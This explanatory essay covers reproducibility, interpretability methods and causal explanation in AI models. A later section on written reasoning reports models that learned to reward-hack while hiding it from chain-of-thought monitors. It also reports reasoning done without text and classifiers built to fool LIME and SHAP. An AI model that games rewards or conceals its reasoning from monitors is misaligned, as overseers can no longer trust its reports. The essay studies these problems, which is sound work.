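Researchers who repeat each other's tests rarely have the same machines. To measure how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding throughout and repeated the tests in different number formats. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps only two to three decimal digits, so the three-digit example above is close to real practice. The 32-bit format keeps about seven.

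In BF16, the accuracy of one model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on that test disappeared, and on the other main tests it never exceeded 0.4 points. The 9-point figure, the most extreme, comes from a model that writes long chains of reasoning, which gives a near-tie many chances to occur, and from a test with only 30 problems, each worth more than three points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model varied by about 1 point. The result still undermines the common practice of running a model once at temperature zero and reporting the score, because on a short test a difference of several points between two such scores may come from the machines used.

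Yuan and colleagues recommend either calculating in 32 bits or doing many random runs and reporting error bars. Calculating in 32 bits normally doubles the memory needed for the weights, so they also propose storing the weights in 16 bits and expanding them to 32 for each calculation.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested the effect of number format alone by running the same models on the same chip in two 16-bit formats. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical results, bit for bit. Between formats, 49 to 100 percent of prompts gave different text, depending on the model and the test. This matters to an auditor because the same published weights may run in one format on her machine and in the other on the developer's.

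Overall scores can hide these differences. One small model solved 27 of 100 mathematics problems in the first format and 28 in the second, but nine of its correct answers appeared only in the first format and ten only in the second, so 19 problems switched between right and wrong. A more accurate model of similar size switched on only 2 percent of problems. In a programming test, only 26 percent of the answers had the same text in both formats, but 98 percent had the same outcome when Du and colleagues ran the code. Identical text is a much stricter requirement than most users need.

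### Does one repeatable answer hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues object to using identical output as the standard for language models. They argue that a model actually produces a set of probabilities over many possible answers, so someone who looks only at the most likely answer may never see the others, including the dangerous ones.

If a model has a probability *q* of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *q* is 1 percent and *k* is 16, this probability is about 15 percent. A tester who checks only the most likely answer would find it harmless and record no risk.

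The paper also reports experiments. On four language-understanding tests with reworded questions, a majority vote over ten random answers held up better than a single greedy answer. A version of Claude kept 85 to 91 percent of its original accuracy with voting and 79 to 82 percent without it. In another test, Llama 3 followed every instruction for a summary 48 percent of the time with greedy decoding and 64 percent of the time when the experimenters took the best of eight random attempts. Both comparisons change the number of answers as well as the randomness, so they show only that many random attempts beat one greedy attempt. The models are also several generations old, and the paper attributes its most alarming pattern, in which more of the risk stays hidden in stronger models, to "our simulations", so its formula is better supported than its measured rates.

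Random sampling is repeatable, however. A computer makes its "random" choices with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random choice of words. It doesn't control rounding, so a seeded run can still change with the server's load. Combining seeds with batch-independent arithmetic controls both. Xin and colleagues did this with three models, generating 512 varied answers from each at temperature 1 and then replaying all 512 bit for bit in different batches.

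A safety tester could therefore draw 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, count the harmful ones and publish the seeds, and anyone with the same model and setup could check every answer. She would measure the distribution that Joshi and colleagues care about while keeping the exact repeatability they distrust. Their objection is a good argument against testing a model with a single answer, but a much weaker one against determinism. Determinism even helps with their goal, because it keeps rounding noise from mixing with the model's real uncertainty. They also accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

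Part of the objection still holds. If a company serves only greedy answers with fixed arithmetic, an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it, knowing it will succeed. Such a system always answers the same prompt in the same way, but people phrase their questions differently, so a tester who tries one wording learns little about how the system will answer another.

### Right once and right every time

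In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measure reliability over both repeated runs and changed wording. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and within a family the task stays the same while names, order or layout change. The team put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

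The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. They got all 16 right for an average of 85.8 percent of families. Small differences on one try became large ones:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

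Deterministic software would not remove either half. A model that sometimes gets a question wrong would instead always get it right or always get it wrong, and a single test could not show how close it came to giving a different answer.

The team kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. The scores also do not show that people are more consistent. Individual volunteers got 91 percent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on one try, and nobody asked the same volunteer twice.

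### Retraining a model

Training also varies with the random starting weights and the order of the shuffled examples, but seeds can fix both. Rounding is harder to control in training than in text generation, because some standard training operations let cores add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek's engineers gave each core its own space for partial results, then combined these in a fixed order. LMSYS reports that two complete training runs of a small model produced identical curves.

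Reproducible runs have practical uses for developers. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions finding hardware faults and tracing sudden jumps in a model's error, since engineers can replay a deterministic run up to the moment it went wrong. Matching arithmetic can also keep training from failing. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the better answers more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how probable the model's words were when it wrote them. If the software that generates the answers and the training software round differently, they calculate different probabilities for the same words.

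Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe already known to be unstable. With ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over 200 steps. With matching arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.84. They ran each version only once, on a small model. Thinking Machines Lab found that a statistical correction could also prevent such a collapse, so exact arithmetic is one of several remedies.

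If the lender's engineers retrain their network with the same seed and get the same weights, they know that they have recorded every step of the process, but not whether the first network was a fluke. To find that out, they have to retrain with different seeds and see how much the results vary. This may also reveal different explanations for the same decision. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers commonly report the average of several randomized runs.

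### What outsiders cannot repeat

An outsider who wanted to retrain a leading model would need its data, its training code, the settings for every stage and a similar set of machines. Developers rarely provide these, as the transparency index showed. Even with full disclosure, most people could not afford the computing. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the American state laws start to apply, and 1,000 such chips would need about eight years. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on making AI systems rebuildable, reasonably asks which parts of the process must be deterministic to meet a given governance requirement, and at what cost. An auditor who only has to confirm that a model gave a certain answer needs the weights and the serving setup, but does not need to repeat the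 training run.

Outsiders who test a closed model cannot count on getting the same result even when they rerun the same test, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer controls the hardware, the number format and the load. The developer can also replace the model without changing its name or telling anyone. In 2024 documentation cited by Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offered users a seed and an identifier for the system's configuration but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

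Developers eventually withdraw their models. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in the summer of 2026 to help select questions for their exam. Before they ran the final evaluation, Google had retired that model and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, its successor. The team members work at Google, but they still left the older model out of the evaluation. A less careful tester might have published the successor's scores under the old name. Publishing a model's weights prevents this problem because anyone can then keep a copy.

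Testers also withhold information. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, so outsiders can't repeat the full exam. They did this to keep the questions out of future training data, because training on them would make the results easy to repeat but worthless.

### Results that repeat and are wrong

Data leakage happens when a model learns from information it will not have in real use, or from the cases meant to test it. It produces wrong results that look excellent and come out the same on every rerun.

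Suppose one of the 200 inputs to the lender's network is the number of phone calls between the lender and the customer. In the old records, these include calls from the collections department about missed payments, so the network learns that customers with many calls tend to default. The engineers test it on records that they set aside before training, as good practice requires, and it predicts default almost perfectly because those records include the same kind of calls. The score is the same when they rerun the test, and it barely changes when they retrain from different random weights. If they publish everything, outsiders will confirm the score too. Then the lender starts using the network on new applicants. The collections department has never called any of them, so the network rates nearly all of them as safe.

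Even testing on new data may not reveal the mistake, because another lender's old records would probably include its own collection calls, and the network would look just as good there. For a sound test, researchers have to give the network only what the lender knows on the day of the application, then wait to see who repays.

Leakage can also occur when the same customer appears in both the training and test records under two account numbers. With language models, the usual worry is that the training text overlaps with the test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well every time by reproducing them, and outsiders can seldom rule this out without the disclosures that the transparency index found missing.

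A related failure can occur without a leak. Joshi and colleagues recount the history of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests from 2018. Within about two years, models matched or exceeded the estimated human score. Other researchers then found that models could exploit accidental patterns in how people had written the questions, and that rewording the questions sharply reduced performance. The high scores were repeatable, but they were not evidence of the understanding that people had inferred from them.

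Rewording the questions exposed the problem in GLUE, and waiting for repayments would expose the problem in the lender's network. But someone who could interpret that network and saw how heavily it relied on phone calls might have caught the mistake before the lender made its first loan.

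## What makes a model interpretable, and do explanations given afterwards count?

An engineer would need to understand only part of how the lender's network works to notice that it relies on phone calls. Lipton separates three levels of understanding that people often treat as one when they call a model interpretable. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to know how it will behave, for example that it will always reach the same solution.

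The table shows how these levels apply to the lender's three rules, its neural network, and a linear model that multiplies each of 5,000 inputs by a weight and adds the results.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | Yes, in under a minute | Yes | Yes. A program can try every combination of cut-offs and keep the best. |
| Linear model, 5,000 inputs | Not in practice | Partly | Yes. Mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution. |
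| Neural network, 50,000 weights | Not in practice | No | No. Training usually works, but nobody can guarantee it beforehand. |

At ten seconds per multiplication, a loan officer would need about 14 hours to work through the linear model and nearly six days of nonstop work for the network. Size matters more here than the type of model. A network with four inputs and two inner units has about ten weights and is easier to work through than the linear model, while a list of 2,000 rules would be too long for anyone to work through. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions is easy to use, but it can have 1,024 endings, which makes the whole tree hard to grasp.

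The linear model is only partly decomposable because the meaning of each weight depends on the other inputs. Lipton's example is a model that predicts flu. Old people are more likely to get vaccinated and may also be more likely to get flu, so a model without age as an input may give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk. If age is included, that weight may change sign. Decomposability also requires each input to mean something. If the lender bought an input called "segment 14" from a data broker, a loan officer could read its weight without knowing what the input meant.

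Lipton points out that people do not meet any of these standards. A loan officer can explain why she refused someone, and her reasons may be useful, even though nobody can trace the decision through her brain. Post-hoc explanations of AI systems can be useful in the same way. They can be words, pictures or similar past cases, but lenders usually use a list of inputs with a number beside each.

### How a post-hoc method explains one refusal

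The applicant's estimated chance of repaying was 84 percent, below the lender's cut-off of 90. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the difference between his estimate and a typical one among his inputs. Suppose the network gives the average customer 94 percent, and the applicant differs from that customer in three ways: he uses 60 percent of his card limit instead of 30, he has made one late payment, and his accounts are younger. SHAP then divides the ten-point difference among these three inputs.

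An engineer first runs the network on every mixture of his values and the average ones. (Real SHAP software averages over many customers instead of using a single average one.)

| Values taken from the applicant | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Card use | 91% |
| Late payment | 93% |
| Young accounts | 92% |
| Card use and late payment | 86% |
| Card use and young accounts | 89% |
| Late payment and young accounts | 91% |
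| All three | 84% |

The effect of card use depends on what else is in the file. By itself, card use lowers the estimate by 3 points, from 94 to 91, but for someone with a late payment the drop is 7 points, from 93 to 86. To account for this, the engineer adds the applicant's values one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and notes how far the estimate falls when card use is added. The six falls are 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7 points, which average 5. The same procedure gives 3 points for the late payment and 2 for the young accounts, for a total of 10. Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members.

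This divides the ten points correctly, but the applicant could easily misread it. If his card use took off 5 points, he might expect that reducing it to the average would bring him to 89 percent and another refusal. The table shows that the network would give him 91 percent, and the lender would approve. High card use and a late payment together lower the figure by more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits this extra reduction between them, although removing either one would eliminate all of it.

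With all 200 inputs, there are about 10<sup>60</sup> mixtures, so the software has to use samples or shortcuts. Some mixtures also describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old who has held credit accounts for 15 years.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one case. The engineer makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose she varies only card use and gets 86 percent when it is 55, 84 percent when it is 60, and 82 percent when it is 65. The line through these results falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of card use, so it predicts that the applicant would reach 90 percent by cutting his card use to 45 and 96 percent by cutting it to 30. But the network gives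 him only 91 percent at 30, so the line is wrong at that distance, and at 45 he might well get another refusal.

LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented cases, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that usually distinguished invented cases from real ones. Their decisions were based on race for real people but on a harmless input for invented cases, so LIME and SHAP often named the harmless input as the reason for the decisions.

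### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that nobody should use a black box with explanations added afterwards for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. If an explanation matched a lender's network on every application, the lender could use the explanation instead of the network. Any explanation simpler than the network must therefore be wrong somewhere, and applicants cannot tell whether it is wrong about them. If a simple model agrees with the network on 90 percent of decisions and the lender uses it to explain them all, one applicant in ten will receive reasons for a decision the network did not make.

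Even when an explanatory model and the original model agree on a decision, they may reach it from different inputs. Rudin's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The reporters based their finding about Black defendants on a regression they fitted to the tool's scores. Rudin objected that the regression treated age too simply, and that COMPAS might depend on race only through age and criminal record. Anyone could have checked this if the COMPAS formula had been published.

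On records with meaningful columns, readable models often make no more mistakes than black boxes, so following her recommendation often doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin's group produced a short rule list from the same Florida data that used only age, sex and prior offenses and predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's model was 67 percent accurate using only age and number of prior convictions, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. But reoffending is a favorable test for simple models because nobody predicts it well, and a complex model can add little when the records contain little information about the outcome. The home-loan records in a contest FICO ran in 2018 are closer to the lender's problem. For that contest, Rudin and colleagues entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

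A study of pneumonia patients in the 1990s did find an opaque model more accurate than a readable one. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network put the first at higher risk 86 percent of the time, and a logistic regression did so 77 percent of the time. The researchers still considered the network too dangerous to use, because a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and nobody could tell what similar patterns the network had learned. Lipton explains that hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that extra care away. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia with a readable model that draws a separate curve for each input. It did about as well as the best opaque models they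 tested, so the better method had removed most of the trade-off.

Readable models do much worse with images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so nobody can write a sensible rule about it. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes an 18-layer network for classifying breast tissue in mammograms that, in clinical use, agreed with experts 94 percent of the time on whether tissue was dense. Rudin's group has built image networks that justify a classification by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples. These lose up to a few points of accuracy, and an ordinary network still computes the comparison. Nobody has built a language model from readable rules that comes close to current ones. Rudin's advice therefore suits a hospital that needs to read scans less well than it suits the lender, which has named columns of data and little to gain from a network.

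### Must a simple explanation be unfaithful?

Afroogh and colleagues turn Rudin's objection into a dilemma for any attempt to explain black boxes to their users. A complete account of what the network does will be as complicated as the network, so the user will not follow it. An account simple enough to follow has to replace the network's variables or leave most of them out, so it is either unfaithful to the network or not known to be faithful. They direct this argument at explanations meant to win users' trust, which was the stated purpose of a large research program started in 2016 by DARPA, the American defense research agency. They accept that the same methods can help engineers find faults.

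They also cite a review by Hoffman of the explanations such systems offered in practice. It covered 34 systems published from 2019 to 2021, drawn from an initial pool of 165 articles, and sorted their explanations into seven types. The simplest type pointed to surface features of the input. The most helpful type, which let the user and the system adapt to each other, was the one developers used least. By this evidence, many explanations were poorer than they had to be, which is a different problem from the dilemma and easier to fix.

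Erasmus and colleagues argue that making a model more complex does not make it less explainable, although many people on both sides assume it does. Philosophers of science have long treated an explanation as a set of premises connected in the right way to the thing explained. In the oldest modern version, from the 1940s, the conclusion is deduced from premises that include a law. For example, one can explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that magnets attract steel and that someone brought a magnet near. Adding friction, distance and the laws of motion makes the explanation longer and harder to understand, but it is still an explanation because the conclusion still follows from the premises.

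The same reasoning applies to the refused applicant. The lender could list his 200 inputs, the 50,000 weights and the rule that estimates of 90 percent or less mean refusal, and the refusal would follow by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues consider three other accounts of explanation, including two that describe causes or mechanisms, and reach the same result. In their view, complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, but *understanding* depends on the audience as well as on the explanation. *Interpretation* means turning an explanation into one that people understand better. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, apply to every decision or only to some, and keep the original's structure or approximate it. LIME, for example, gives an approximate interpretation of a single decision.

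Some philosophers reply that an explanation nobody can understand has failed as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people often explain things they do not understand, especially while learning. They admit that their view counts many unsatisfying accounts as explanations.

Their argument only moves the applicant's dilemma. He already has an explanation in their sense, and the difficulty is now interpreting it without introducing errors. But an interpretation can be both simple and exact if it covers only part of what the network does. For example, the lender could tell him, "If you used 30 percent of your card limit and nothing else changed, our estimate would be 91 percent and we would approve the loan." This is short and true of the network, and running the network once would confirm it, but it is very incomplete. Afroogh and colleagues define completeness separately from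 faithfulness, so the conflict is a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, not a contradiction.

Partial explanations can mislead because someone has to choose what to include. The lender could mention card use and omit the applicant's neighborhood, even if the neighborhood mattered more. Lipton asked how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not merely soothing. He suggested that explanations should rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and that people should have a way to contest them. The lender's claim about card use could be shown to be false, but to contest what the lender left out, the applicant would need someone who can run the network on other questions too.

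### Looking inside the network

LIME and SHAP treat a network as a box with inputs and an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside the network while it runs and try to work out what its parts compute. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activity inside the first using a few *features* out of thousands or millions. Each feature is a pattern involving many units. The researchers look at which texts activate a feature, label it, and then turn it up or down to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

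In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced such features in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. Given 36 + 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit. But when they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. No one could have discovered from that explanation alone that the model had added the numbers differently.

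The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It depends on a second network that only approximates the first, so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations still applies, although tests that change the features provide some protection. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that such features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, and it moved effort away from this approach.

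As of late 2026, researchers can trace particular behaviors in large models, and AI systems have begun to interpret some very small networks in full, as in the experiments by Takehi and colleagues. But no one can give a complete account of a leading model. If researchers search a model for a harmful tendency and find nothing, they cannot conclude that the tendency is absent, because they do not know how much of the model they have missed. Afroogh and colleagues add that a detailed account of a model's internal logic may be very complex. Such an account also describes the model rather than the world.

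### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which makes it look like an especially convenient explanation. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. This text, called a chain of thought, is not simply a post-hoc explanation, because it helps produce the answer.

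A model has to do at least some of the work in its written reasoning when a problem needs many steps, but on an easier problem it can compute the answer internally and write reasoning that has little to do with that computation. In its studies of misbehaving models, Anthropic uses reasoning transcripts as evidence but treats them cautiously because they may be unfaithful.

A training run at Google shows how developers can make this evidence worse. The problem in the run was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run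 was small and did not contribute to any released model.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

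The 61 percent measures a fall in telltale words, though people have summarized it as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently and 888 openly. If the 26 percent rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 silently and 801 openly. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10 percent, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. The real numbers are not public, and signs of hacking may not track shortcuts exactly, but the figures fit a model that used fewer telltale words even when it mentioned a shortcut. The 36.4 percent is the share of shortcuts that were silent, not a share of all tasks.

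The evidence that the penalty caused the change is fairly good for a single experiment. In a comparable run where the penalty was kept from affecting the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. A monitor who searched the first run's reasoning for suspicious words would have seen apparent improvement while the behavior got worse. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

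Developers can get a similar result without targeting the model's reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a report by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes training open models with a common penalty that keeps a model's word choices close to what they were before training. The models still learned to hack the tasks, but they wrote their reasoning as if they were solving them. One plausible explanation is that the models rarely wrote about cheating before this training, so the penalty discouraged them from writing about it.

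Changes in design may also make written reasoning less informative. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that passes the model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next word. The model can then do more of its reasoning without producing any text. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

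In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two abilities that would make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. The ability to solve problems without writing anything down improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The ability to control what goes into the reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. They call both imperfect measures but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

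The trend is not uniform, and developers can miss it. Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A high score on that test shows only that a model can shape its reasoning when asked, not that it does so to mislead anyone. To find out whether a model used a step it wrote down, an experimenter has to change that step and see whether the answer changes.

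## When does an explanation name a cause, and a cause of what?

Changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes tests whether the step is a cause of the answer. Reading the transcript shows only which steps and answers go together, which can happen without one causing the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around this difference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he divides questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining.

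*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the levels with everyday medicine. The question about seeing is what a symptom indicates about a disease. The question about doing is whether a headache will go away if the patient takes aspirin. The question about imagining is whether the aspirin stopped the headache, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the same person at the same time without the pill.

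Seeing is usually written *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where someone observed *x*. Doing is written *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone sets *x* from outside (an intervention). Under Pearl's rule, information from one level can answer questions at that level or below, but not above it.

### One hospital, three answers

The three answers can be far apart. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, and nobody else. Five percent of the asthma patients die, compared with 10 percent of the others. Without intensive care, 20 percent of the asthma patients would die. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is real.)

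A structural causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable is produced from its causes. This one needs an equation for care, an equation for death, and a hidden variable that stands for everything else about a patient. The hidden variable is a frailty number from 1 to 100, where 1 is the frailest and every number is equally likely.

- **Care:** a patient gets intensive care if they have asthma, and otherwise does not.
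- **Death:** an asthma patient in intensive care dies if their number is 5 or lower, and an asthma patient without it dies if the number is 20 or lower. A patient without asthma dies if the number is 10 or lower.

To answer a question about seeing, an analyst leaves the equations alone and counts. Among asthma patients, 5 percent die.

To work out the effect of an intervention, she applies the do-operator, which replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value. Here she replaces the care equation with "no intensive care" for everyone. The death equation is unchanged, and it now gives asthma patients a 20 percent risk of death.

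A question about imagining concerns a particular case, such as whether an asthma patient who survived with intensive care would have died without it. The analyst first uses the patient's survival to narrow down the hidden variable, which must be between 6 and 100. The analyst then changes the care equation to remove intensive care and works out the result. The patient would have died if her number was between 6 and 20, which is 15 of the 95 possibilities, or about 16 percent.

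That last answer depends on something no hospital could measure. Suppose that intensive care also kills some people who would have recovered without it, so that asthma patients with a number of 96 or higher die in intensive care, and those with a number of 20 or lower die without it. The death rates are still 5 and 20 percent, and no experiment comparing groups of patients could distinguish this version from the original. But now 20 of the 95 possible survivors, or about 21 percent, owe their lives to the treatment.

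### What the pneumonia models learned

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), found that their newer readable model, like the one from the 1990s, linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Their records covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. One reason for the lower risk was that patients with asthma were treated aggressively. Another, given in slides from a talk by Caruana (2017), is that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The model's 46 inputs describe patients' histories, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not their treatment, so the data would not have revealed the first reason.

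The pattern correctly answers a question about seeing, because asthma patients who received the usual care did die less often. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, which is a question about doing. With the invented numbers, if a hospital sent home 1,000 asthma patients as low-risk, 200 of them would die instead of 50.

A model like this can meet the other three demands. The hospital could publish it, and any doctor could read how asthma affects its predictions. Retraining it on the same records would give the same result, and so would repeating the study at another hospital that treats asthma patients the same way.

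Because Caruana and colleagues could read the model, they noticed the asthma term and could delete it or redraw it by hand. They also noticed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of another talk on this work, the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had also learned that chest pain lowers risk. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system that had exposed the asthma problem had not learned this pattern. The newer model also predicted lower risk for patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement, presumably because doctors do not order that test for people who look healthy.

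But the model could only show a suspicious pattern, and people who knew how hospitals worked had to supply the cause. Caruana and colleagues write, "The model is not causal", and leave experts to infer the reasons behind its predictions. Deleting a term also only partly fixes the model. In the invented hospital, a model without the asthma term would predict a risk of at most 10 percent for asthma patients, half their real risk at home.

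That hospital's records could not provide the correct figure of 20 percent, even if they listed every treatment, because every asthma patient received intensive care. A real hospital might have a few asthma patients who did not receive it, but its doctors probably judged them to be milder cases. The direct way to find the figure would be to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients at random, but Caruana notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

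### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Changing the asthma entry in a patient's file from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, so the entry is a cause of the prediction, just as the credit limit was a cause of the lender's decision. This causal explanation of the model is correct, but it misleads a doctor who wants to know about pneumonia.

Afroogh and colleagues sort explanations by whether they concern the model or the world, and by whether they rest on a causal relationship or only an association. The table applies their four types to an imaginary pneumonia model that uses the asthma entry and ignores wheezing.

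| Explanation | What it gets right or wrong |
|---|---|
| "The predicted risk is low because the file records asthma." | It correctly names a cause in the model. |
| "The predicted risk is low because the file records wheezing." | It mistakes an association for a cause in the model. Patients who wheeze often have asthma, but changing the wheezing entry does nothing. |
| "Asthma protects patients, because the prediction falls when we enter it." | It mistakes a cause in the model for a cause in the world. |
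| "Wheezing protects patients, because those who wheeze get low predictions." | It mistakes an association in the model for a cause in the world. |

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe the model by default, but that words like "reason" and "decision factor" lead people to interpret the explanations as claims about the world. They describe a language model that chose imaging protocols in neuroradiology. An explanation method highlighted words whose removal made the model much less accurate. Experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts and picked out generic or irrelevant terms.

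Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlights misrepresented how the model reasoned. The removal test suggests instead that the model did depend on those words, and that the experts had discovered it depended on the wrong ones. An explanation can look bad because it is unfaithful or because it is faithful to a bad model, and a doctor cannot tell which by judging the highlighted words.

### An input that matters only to the model

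An input can strongly affect a model's output without having any association with the thing the model predicts. Suppose a cook wants to know how much flour is in a bowl. The best estimate is the scale reading for the full bowl minus the reading for the empty one. This estimate depends on the weight of the bowl, although heavy bowls do not contain more flour than light ones.

The same thing can be shown exactly. Let the target *z* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *n* be noise that is independent of *z*. The model receives two inputs:

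*x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + *n*

*x*<sub>2</sub> = *n*

The best predictor subtracts one from the other:

*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*

The model is always right. But *x*<sub>2</sub> alone does not help predict the target, because the noise is independent of the target. When *x*<sub>2</sub> is 3, the target is +1 half of the time, as it is for any other value. If an engineer changes *x*<sub>2</sub> from 3 to 4 and leaves *x*<sub>1</sub> alone, however, the output falls by one point. So *x*<sub>2</sub> is a cause of the output, but is neither a cause of the target nor associated with it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, since the model uses it to remove noise from another input. Afroogh and colleagues suggest that age could be a suppressor variable in a loan model, which might use it to correct other inputs even if age did not predict default.

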